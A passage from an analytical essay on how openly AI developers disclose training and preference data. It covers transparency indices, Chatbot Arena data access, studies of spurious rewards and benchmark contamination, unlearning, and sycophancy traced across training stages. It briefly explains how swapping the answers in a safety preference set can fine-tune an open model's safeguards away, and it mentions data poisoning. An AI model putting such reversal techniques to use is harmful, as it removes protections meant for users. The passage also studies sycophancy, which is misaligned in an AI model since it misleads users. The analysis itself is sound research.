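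Chalkidis names industrial secrecy as a likely cause of the decline, but gives more weight to three others. Companies have turned their attention to reasoning, images and software agents. They may have nothing new to report about human feedback. And labels and answers from AI models have replaced much of the human work. These are good reasons for a shorter account, but they don't explain why the Claude 4 and GPT-5 documents leave unclear whether and how the companies used human preferences.

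The audit's documents end in August 2025, so it does not cover system cards published in 2026. It also leaves out DeepSeek, Mistral and Ai2's Olmo. If it had included Olmo, the decline would look limited to large companies rather than spread across the field.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency, covering topics such as training data, energy use and whistleblower protection. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time before discussing their disagreements. The average score was just over 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

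Training data was among the weakest areas. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any third party has access to it, and whether the description is good enough for someone else to replicate it. Companies earned 15 percent of these points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. Another twelve indicators are closer to the concerns of alignment research. They cover how a company acquired its data, including the instructions it gave to people who produced data and how it paid them. Google and Meta each met four of the twelve, Anthropic three and OpenAI one.

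The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. Four companies joined the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney), and all of them scored below the average. For the nine companies in both editions, the published scores imply an average of about 49 in 2025, five or six points lower than in 2024. Within that group, some scores rose a lot and others fell a lot.

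| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report about their own practices, but only 30 percent did in 2025. The team relied on public documents for the others it scored. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high, partly because they disclosed information that outsiders could not have found. Some of Mistral's fall may therefore reflect its absence from the process, although refusing to answer questions also makes a company less open.

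Some changes in disclosure don't depend on how it is scored. AI21 Labs reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 and gave no figure for its 2025 model. Meta stopped disclosing the instructions it gave to people who created data. These cases are better evidence of a decline than the averages, but there are only a few of them.

IBM is the main counterexample. It met all 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, including every one on training data, and its score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Scores vary widely even among companies in the same industry and under the same laws, which Wan and colleagues take as evidence that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it.

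IBM's position makes disclosure easier, though. Its business customers want assurance that a model's training data won't get them into trouble, and it put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million. It isn't competing to have the most capable assistant. The large companies that are (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked near the middle, which suggests they face similar pressures.

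A high score also doesn't mean that anyone can download the data, because a company earns the access point if any third party can see it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point to a company that says so clearly. IBM has shown that a commercial developer can describe its data thoroughly, but a description discloses less than publishing the preference pairs would.

### Competition, copyright and contracts

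Anthropic said it withheld information for 27 of the 100 indicators to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". That reason fits preference data well, because good comparisons are expensive to collect but take up little space, and another company can train on them almost as soon as it downloads them.

According to Chalkidis, Meta first trained Llama 2's reward models on public data, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF and OpenAI's published comparisons, while its own annotators were still working. It then collected 1.4 million comparisons of its own and released none. Anthropic's openness had helped a competitor that shared no comparisons in return, and any company considering a similar release would expect the same.

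But preference data loses competitive value over time. Heavily post-trained models often benefit more from on-policy data, so a rival gains little today from knowing which of two 2023 answers an annotator preferred. A researcher could still use that pair to study how the 2023 model came to behave as it did. Competition is therefore a good reason to withhold this year's comparisons, but a much weaker reason to withhold those used to train a retired model. Prompts are an exception because they stay useful longer.

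Competition also doesn't easily explain why companies don't disclose where annotators live or how they are recruited. Chalkidis points to press reports since 2023 about companies outsourcing this work, mainly to poorer countries. He shows that recent documentation leaves annotators out, and argues that this hides how much annotators contribute to the models. It is harder to establish whether companies leave them out to avoid criticism of pay and working conditions.

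Copyright matters mainly for pre-training text, which developers gather from websites and books with many owners. A precise list of sources would help those owners sue. Wan and colleagues cite current lawsuits as a reason for secrecy about training data, and note that Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. This motive is inferred. Google, which gave more specific reasons than most companies, didn't mention copyright, but a company in that position has little to gain from saying it fears being sued.

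The same argument is much weaker for preference data. Paid annotators usually write the prompts under contract, and models write the answers, so few outsiders have a claim. Exceptions include prompts that ask for a summary of a newspaper article and contain its text. If a competitor's model wrote some of the answers, the competitor's terms of service may also restrict their use in training.

Contracts with data vendors mainly affect human preference data and hardly touch text from the web. Lambert reports that their default terms forbid publication, so a laboratory can't simply release comparisons it has paid for. But the laboratory agreed to those terms and could have asked for others. Nvidia's HelpSteer releases show that a company can collect human comparisons and publish them. Contracts are therefore a real obstacle to releasing old data, but the terms for new data are partly the developer's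 own choice. The companies don't report how much vendors charge for the right to publish or how often vendors refuse it.

### Harm to users and the public

Two other reasons concern people outside the company, and they make a stronger case for withholding some of the data. One is users' privacy. Of the roughly 51,000 prompts in InstructGPT's preference data, about 41,000 came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI filtered out prompts with personal information before training, but names and phone numbers are easier to filter out than the details of someone's life. Suppose a teacher in a small town asks an assistant how to tell her school about a rare illness. Even with her name removed, a colleague might recognise her from the details, and other people could link the conversation to her public profiles. A model trained on the published text might also repeat parts of it.

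Privacy is therefore a good reason not to publish real users' conversations without their consent. It also applies to pre-training text, since web pages contain personal details, although many of those were already public. It doesn't apply in the same way to comparisons like those in HH-RLHF, where paid workers wrote the prompts and could have known that others would read them. Nor is it a reason to withhold annotators' instructions or the number of comparisons. Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI don't explain in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a user's data from the training corpus after a deletion request. Explaining this would help users without exposing anyone's personal details.

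The other reason is the risk of misuse. To collect the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked workers to provoke its model into harmful answers and to choose the more harmful of two answers. A dataset made this way records which attacks succeeded and the answers they produced. Someone with bad intentions could reuse the attacks on other models or read the answers.

They could also train on the data in reverse. The DPO loss doesn't depend on which answer is safe, so if someone swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a safety dataset, the same procedure trains a model towards the unsafe answers. Anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can do this, so a detailed collection of refusals and harmful replies can be used to remove safeguards as well as build them.

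The danger of publishing rejected answers depends on the model that wrote them, and it has grown. Chalkidis notes that developers' lists of harms, which once concentrated on offensive or illegal content, now include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A 2022 chatbot's rejected answers were unlikely to help anyone much with such attacks, but those from a leading current model might contain a working exploit. Published prompts can also end up in models' training data, and then they no longer test how a model handles an attack it hasn't seen.

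A developer could answer much of this objection by withholding only the dangerous data. Comparisons that show whether annotators reward flattery, excessive length or false confidence contain little that could hurt anyone, and they are relevant to many of the questions alignment researchers ask. Sorting the data takes work, though, and missing even one dangerous answer in a million might matter. A company also has to guess which answers will still look harmless in a few years. A developer can reasonably withhold whole categories for these reasons, but fear of misuse can't justify withholding everything.

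Google raised a different security concern with the index team, data poisoning. If attackers know which sources a company trains on, they can plant text there and influence the next model. The risk applies mostly to pre-training text, because anyone can edit a wiki or buy an expired web domain, but few people can insert their own judgements into a vendor's annotation project.

### Feedback that only the operator sees

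A company that published every annotator's comparison would still not have shared what it learns from running a product. It can record whether users click a thumbs-up, ask for another answer, rephrase the question or give up. It can also show two versions of a model to different users and compare what they do next. This information costs little to collect once the product is popular, and it comes from people with real problems to solve.

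Outside researchers need this data to study problems such as sycophancy. If users approve of answers that agree with them, training on their approval could make a model more agreeable and less accurate. To test whether that happened, a researcher would want the ratings, the rated conversations, and the versions of the model before and after training, but only the operator has all three. The operator can share summaries without exposing individual users, and Wan and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing an analysis of a million consumer conversations. But summaries of what people talked about don't show which answers they approved of.

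Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, is the best-known public substitute. Academic researchers started it, and visitors supply the prompts and votes for free. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that academic and commercial developers do not benefit from it to a similar degree. The study examined records of about 2 million of the site's comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

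"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Chatbot Arena data, and Google 19.2 percent, through the comparisons their models took part in. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8 percent, 68 times the combined share of Ai2, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley, which was less than 1 percent. Across all providers, proprietary models received 61.4 percent, 83 open-weight models 29.7 percent, and 41 fully open models 8.9 percent.

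Several practices produced the gap. Arena showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3 percent. Arena also retired open models at a somewhat higher rate than closed ones. Some companies tested many unreleased versions at once, and each version received its own prompts. Meta had 27 on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions of a model instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

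A developer's access to Arena data also depends on who runs its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to it. A developer that only publishes weights doesn't see those prompts, because someone else runs the model. It could use Arena's public releases, or ask for 20 percent of the data involving its own model. The largest inequality was in prompts, because the rule for votes was more even. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, promised to release 20 percent of the votes to everyone periodically, and to give providers on request an early look at the part involving their models.

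To test how useful Arena data is, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 percent Arena data. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy fine-tuned without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the time, the 30 percent copy won 42.7 percent, and the 70 percent copy won 49.9 percent, more than double the first. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, in the same order.

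The experiment shows that conversations from a service are very useful for pleasing that service's users, but gives no evidence that they make a model more knowledgeable. The team measured success with an automated judge on old prompts, so the doubling doesn't translate directly into places on the live leaderboard. The team also had an interest in the outcome. Most members worked for Cohere, which had several models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of those models less often than its competitors. They disclose this in the paper.

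Arena's organisers objected to several claims. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the share of open models at 40.9 percent and says the study understated it by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, since the study's figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's number. The reply also does not refute the concentration among a few companies, because Meta's widely used Llama models count as open.

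The organisers also disputed how much a company gains in the rankings by testing many versions privately and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent estimates of this gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The Decoder reported that the organisers said they try to accommodate every provider that asks for private tests, within their capacity. LMArena also defends showing some models more often than others, saying that it favours new models to collect enough votes on them quickly and popular models because visitors come to try the best ones.

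The two sides disagree more about whether the advantage is unfair than about the facts. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) summarises the organisers' view that access to the data is good because it helps developers meet the preferences of millions of people. He replies that in that case Arena should release all of it. Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy, updated in April 2026, publicly available models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with exceptions for new and leading ones, and the site keeps a public list of the models it retires. Providers may still test several unreleased versions, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

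Even complete Arena data would not fully replace a company's own records. Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers, and many come to test models with puzzles. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes much of the work people now give assistants, such as reviewing a long contract or a large program.

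## What cannot be learned from weights alone

One could object that outside researchers don't need the training data if they can download a model's weights. Alignment researchers mostly want to know how a model behaves and how to change its behaviour, and they can study both on the finished model.

Outsiders can do a lot of research with a model's weights. They can run a fixed version of the model on as many prompts as they can afford, read the exact probability of every token, and repeat the test years later. They can fine-tune the model, for instance to see how little training it takes to remove its refusals. They can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes in predicting the next token. A common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true.

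Researchers cannot interpret a result from weights alone when its meaning depends on what was in the training data. A dispute about mathematics training is the clearest example.

### Higher scores from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. Normally a program gives an answer one point if it is correct and none otherwise. The researchers replaced this rule with progressively worse ones and tested the resulting models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent.

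| What earned the point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 |
| Chance (a coin flip) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

A coin flip produced nearly three quarters of the improvement that correct marking did.

The team then repeated the experiment on eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every non-random reward, including the reward for wrong answers. Meta's Llama 3 models and Ai2's OLMo 2 rarely gained from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and sometimes got worse.

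This matters for alignment because researchers want ways to train models on tasks that people can't mark reliably. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the other models they tested, so a researcher who had tried them only on Qwen would have greatly overestimated their usefulness.

### How a random reward can change a model

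The team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question, then raises the probability of tokens in answers with above-average rewards and lowers it for tokens in answers with below-average rewards. With random rewards, these changes don't quite cancel out over time, because GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one round of updates.

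Let $r$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the round, and let $\epsilon$ be the limit, here 0.2. When the rewards are random, the average push on the token is proportional to

$$G(r) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } r < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le r \le 1+\epsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } r > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive constant. Training pushes a token back up if its probability has fallen by more than a fifth, and back down if it has risen by more than a fifth.

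*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this favours tokens that were already likely. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$. No probability can exceed 1, so the downward push never happens. The upward push still can, because the probability may fall below the lower limit of 0.68. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates mostly keep the probability between them, where the average push is zero.

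Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model was already very likely to write. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although single runs could still rise or fall by chance. In a February 2026 revision, they made clipping their main explanation and warned that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any improvement in ability. In the ICML 2026 version, they recommend that researchers include spurious rewards as a control when testing a new method.

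But clipping doesn't explain why the answers that Qwen was already likely to give were so often right.

### A useful habit or memorized answers

Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing code. Before the extra training, the model wrote Python in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and answers without it 28.0 percent. (The paper also gives 35.0 percent for answers without code, but only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without the extra training, while the same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. The team conjectures that Qwen's pre-training data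 contained many solutions written in code.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the training data contained the test questions, so they gave models the first part of each question and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as in the original, with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power", although the number $2^{24}$ cannot be inferred from that opening. It also gave the right answer, 7.

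The table shows how often two models, given the first 60 percent of a question, reproduced the rest exactly. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, Qwen's figure was 2 percent. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many MATH-500 questions or close copies.

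To test whether memorization also explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

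The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the shortened questions are for contamination. Long calculations with decimal answers are unlike competition problems, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The reward also differed. The model almost never got every decimal right, so the team gave partial credit for close answers. The two explanations also overlap, since some of Qwen's answers to the shortened questions contained valid Python, and a memorized solution may itself be code.

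Changing the numbers in the questions doesn't settle the dispute either. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate after this change, as a model with a general technique would. But a model trained on near-copies of the test questions that differ only in their numbers might stay accurate too, and Lambert notes in his textbook that some models have trained on such copies. Lambert, who co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*, writes that random rewards should raise scores only if the model has certain types of contamination.

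*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports a counterexample in which wrong or random rewards also helped a Llama model on two types of logic puzzle. The puzzles suited the model, and the paper treats them as uncontaminated. Llama almost never wrote code to solve them. So a model can benefit from spurious rewards without memorized answers or a coding habit, but this doesn't show whether memorization or coding helped Qwen on MATH-500.

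Part of the gain may come from how researchers measured the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower on questions in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the models back to their scores without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the team behind the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several reinforcement learning papers, including the one on the original experiment, for starting scores that were too low, and argue that training should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

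### Why the training data is needed

An invented example shows why test scores can't distinguish a memory from a habit. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and model A's pre-training data included 200 of them with solutions. At first A recalls 100 of those solutions and solves 90 of the other 300 questions, for a score of $190/500 = 38$ percent. Training on random rewards makes A give its most likely answers more often. It now recalls 180 solutions and still solves 90 of the other questions, so its score rises 16 points to $270/500 = 54$ percent even though it has learned no mathematics.

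None of the questions were in model B's data. B has a good method, which is right 62 percent of the time, and a poor one, which is right 22 percent of the time. At first it uses the good method on 40 percent of questions and scores $0.4 \times 62 + 0.6 \times 22 = 38$ percent. Random rewards raise that share to 80 percent, and the score becomes $0.8 \times 62 + 0.2 \times 22 = 54$ percent.

Models A and B have the same score as each other before training and again after it. Someone with A's training data could search it for the test questions, find 200 of them, and see that A's score rose by 40 points on those and not at all on the rest. A search of B's data would find none of the questions. People who have only the weights could test both models on new questions, where A would stay at 30 percent and B would still improve from 38 to 54. But the new questions have to match the old ones in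 style and difficulty, and real models may rely on both memorized answers and learned habits.

Because Qwen's training data is not public, researchers have had to make assumptions about it that they cannot check. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains the effect of random rewards through clipping and entropy (how widely a model spreads its probabilities). For its experiments, it needed training problems that were not already in Qwen2.5-Math's training data. It could only note that its datasets were not among the sources Alibaba had listed, and write "we believe" that there was no overlap.

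*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) makes fuller use of the weights by looking for the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. To choose questions for these tests, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. In the invented example, this rule would also label every question that B newly solved as leaked, although B's data contained none of them. The study may well have found layers that matter for the change in answers, but showing that they retrieve memorized text would require better evidence of leakage.

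Outsiders can check directly whether Olmo 3's training data contains benchmark questions. Ettinger and colleagues searched the midtraining and long-document data for matches with the benchmarks they use, and removed the matches. They concentrated on these stages because earlier research suggests that memorization is strongest near the end of training. Others can repeat the search with stricter settings. It may still miss reworded questions, and finding a question in the data doesn't prove that the model answered it from memory. To test that, researchers have to retrain the model without the question.

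Contamination affects preference data too. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a public set of 80,000 preference pairs that overlapped with RewardBench, a test for reward models. The developers removed about 3,000 pairs and retrained their models, which then scored higher in every category except chat. The overlap hadn't inflated the overall scores, but finding that out required access to the data.

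### How often a model met a fact

Unlearning means trying to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as someone's private details or information that could help an attacker. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) asked whether facts that appear more often in the pre-training data are harder to remove.

In an initial controlled experiment, they invented 10,000 people, wrote biographies for them, and trained small models with 20 to 210 million parameters on the text. Some people's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others'. They then used several methods to make the models forget facts about either group. One method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training so that the correct answer becomes less likely.

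After gradient ascent on employers, the smallest model answered fewer than 20 percent of direct questions correctly, both for people who had appeared more often in its training data and for those who had appeared less often. But when the team gave it the start of a biography, it was still about 20 points better at filling in the employer for the people who had appeared more often. The larger models retained even more of this information that direct questions did not reveal.

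The team then used OLMo-7B, an earlier Ai2 model, because they could search Dolma, its pre-training corpus. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. "China" and "Beijing" appeared together about 28 million times, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" about 44,000 times. They sorted the facts into three groups by frequency and tried to remove 100 facts at a time, drawn from either the most or the least frequent group.

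Rare facts were consistently easier to remove than common ones. In some cases the model stopped giving a common fact when asked, but could still judge almost perfectly whether an answer about it was true or false. A developer who tested only direct questions might conclude that a fact had been removed when an attacker could still extract it.

With only the weights, the team could have seen that some facts were harder to remove, but could not have related this to how often each fact appeared in the training data. In Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo*, Krishnan says such studies are "either infeasible or irrelevant" without models like Olmo. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its model, and "infeasible" is a little strong. A researcher studying a closed model's knowledge of capitals could use counts from a public corpus as a rough substitute, since Beijing is surely mentioned more often than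 Oranjestad in any large collection of web text. This would work much less well for dangerous knowledge, because the developer may have filtered some of the text about it out of the training data.

The real-world experiment also can't separate the effect of frequency from the effects of other things that go with it. For example, a model has probably learned many other facts about China that support the link to Beijing. The experiment with invented biographies avoids this problem, but its models were tiny.

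### Inferring what was in hidden data

Outsiders can still learn something about training data they can't see. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. Failure to reproduce a passage is much weaker evidence that it was absent, since models don't memorize everything they train on. A match also doesn't show how often the passage appeared or whether the developer knew it was there.

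Other methods look for weaker traces, such as unusually high probabilities for the test material. They suit pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, which directly raise the probability of the training text. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model generates itself, so it leaves different traces. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors performed close to random guessing on contamination from reinforcement learning, and that its own method did up to 30 percent better. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that later reinforcement learning can also hide contamination from an earlier stage.

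Detectors have improved since, but researchers need models with known training data to test them. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested its detector on 700 questions that had been in the training data of both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Its accuracy-based measure gave a confidence of 0.992 that Olmo 3 was contaminated, but only 0.879 for OLMo 2. A second measure, based on token probabilities, gave 0.995 for OLMo 2. *LaRA* (2026), which looks for traces of contamination in a model's internal layers, used three models with public reinforcement learning data. For each, it compared 30 training problems with 30 from a 2026 competition. With so few problems, a detector might partly be picking up differences in style or difficulty. Nobody can check whether such methods are equally accurate on a company's model while the company keeps its training data secret.

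Preference data is harder still to infer. In RLHF the assistant learns only from the reward model's scores, so it may be unable to reproduce any of the comparisons. Outsiders can learn slightly more about the data used in DPO. If a developer releases the weights from before and after DPO, anyone can calculate how much the training changed the probability of each of two answers, and so which one it favoured. But many sets of comparisons could have produced the same change, and the calculation can't recover the annotators' instructions or how often they disagreed.

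## Tracing a behaviour to the training stage and examples behind it

Researchers usually blame preference data for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, because annotators may favour answers that agree with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer.

That finding doesn't show whether a model was already sycophantic before it saw any preference data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out that later papers widely repeated the explanation without testing the earlier stages. They tested those stages in three models whose developers publish checkpoints from each one.

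### Sycophancy at each stage

Yang and colleagues ran three published benchmarks on checkpoints of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine and challenges the model's answers with AI-written rebuttals. The mildest rebuttal only gives a different answer, and the strongest cites an invented paper. The score is the share of challenges that made the model abandon a correct answer. In a set of opinion questions by Ethan Perez and colleagues, the user describes their background and beliefs and then asks which side the model takes. The score is how often the model sides with the user, and 50 percent is neutral. ELEPHANT consists mainly of requests for personal advice and counts how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

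The table shows the scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion questions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion questions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
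| Opinion questions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every model's score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

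Comparing whole scores overstates the case, though. On the opinion questions, Olmo 3's base model already scored 88 percent as high as the model did after preference training. The changes between stages are more informative. Olmo 3's score on those questions rose by 8.0 points during SFT, 2.2 during preference training and 11.7 during the last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. It isn't obvious why that last stage should make a model agree with people's politics. For Tülu 3, preference training accounts for 7.2 of the 21.4 points between the base and final models, or about a third.

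Three of the four increases from preference training were also in Olmo 3, which became more sycophantic on every benchmark, though by 4 points at most. Some changes within ELEPHANT were larger than its average shows. Part of the benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and readers had decided that these posters did. On these posts, preference training raised the share of Olmo 3's answers that validated the poster's feelings from 74.0 to 87.6 percent, and the share that avoided direct guidance from 65.8 to 83.9 percent. The share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 87.7 to 70.5 percent. Of these three measures, the average in the table includes only validation.

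The base models' scores are the least reliable, because base models often ramble or invent another question instead of answering. Yang and colleagues filtered out such responses, leaving 15 to 48 percent of the base models' output on the advice questions. AI models also judged the responses on every benchmark. These problems affect the later checkpoints less, and the gap between those checkpoints and people is large. On ELEPHANT's open advice questions, people validated the asker's feelings 19 percent of the time, while the SFT checkpoints did so 65 to 84 percent of the time.

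### Scoring the training data

Those results needed only the checkpoints. To identify which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern in each model's activations that accompanies sycophancy, then measured how strongly the training examples produced it.

They started from 450 of the opinion questions. In a typical one, a researcher named Mark explains that he values work on interpreting language models. He then asks whether the model agrees that most such work is on the wrong track, with (A) for agree and (B) for disagree. The team ran the model on the question followed by B, which matches Mark's view, and again on the question followed by A, and recorded the activations at the final letter. The rest of the text is identical, so subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves the difference between siding with Mark and contradicting him. The average of these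 differences is the sycophancy direction:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations at one layer, $p_i$ is a question, $c_i^{+}$ is the letter that agrees with the user, $c_i^{-}$ is the other letter, and $N$ is 450. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half of the questions, so that the direction would not simply encode which letter was chosen.

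To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the team added it to the activations while the models answered 20 open questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an AI judge's sycophancy rating rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. For Olmo 3, the rating barely changed, from 27.2 to 28.0, although subtracting the direction lowered it to 16.2.

The score of a training example $x$ is then

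$$s(x) = \left(\bar{a}(x) - \mu\right)\cdot \hat{v}$$

where $\bar{a}(x)$ is the example's average activation, $\mu$ is the average over a sample of the model's training data, and $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one. An average piece of training text scores zero.

SFT and preference examples scored the same for SmolLM3 (0.025). Preference examples scored higher for Olmo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and lower for Tülu 3 (0.001 against 0.014). But SmolLM3 saw 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, Olmo 3 saw 17 times as many, and Tülu 3 saw 7 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy in total.

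This evidence is weaker than the benchmark scores. The team didn't remove the high-scoring data and retrain, so the evidence is only correlational. The highest-scoring examples often described named people and contained words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. The average score in preference data is also the wrong comparison, because DPO learns from the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers scored higher in all three families, so the preference labels did favour the direction.

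Preference training could also have caused some of the sycophancy in the SFT data, because language models already trained on preferences wrote much of it. As a first check, the team scored the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and it came out lower than both kinds of training data. But that dataset consists of Reddit comments written by people, so the result is weak evidence about text that assistants write. For Tülu 3, the team had to score a substitute for the pre-training text, because the base model is Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pre-training text is not public.

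So preference labels are not the only source of sycophancy in these three small models, and probably not the main one. Models from the companies that collect the most human feedback could be different, and nobody outside those companies can run the same comparison on them.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Yang and colleagues started from a known behaviour, whereas *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts from a preference dataset and predicts, before training, which behaviours it will strengthen or weaken. Goodfire, the company behind the research, specialises in interpreting the inner workings of neural networks. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* describes the work more plainly. Both publications use the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data.

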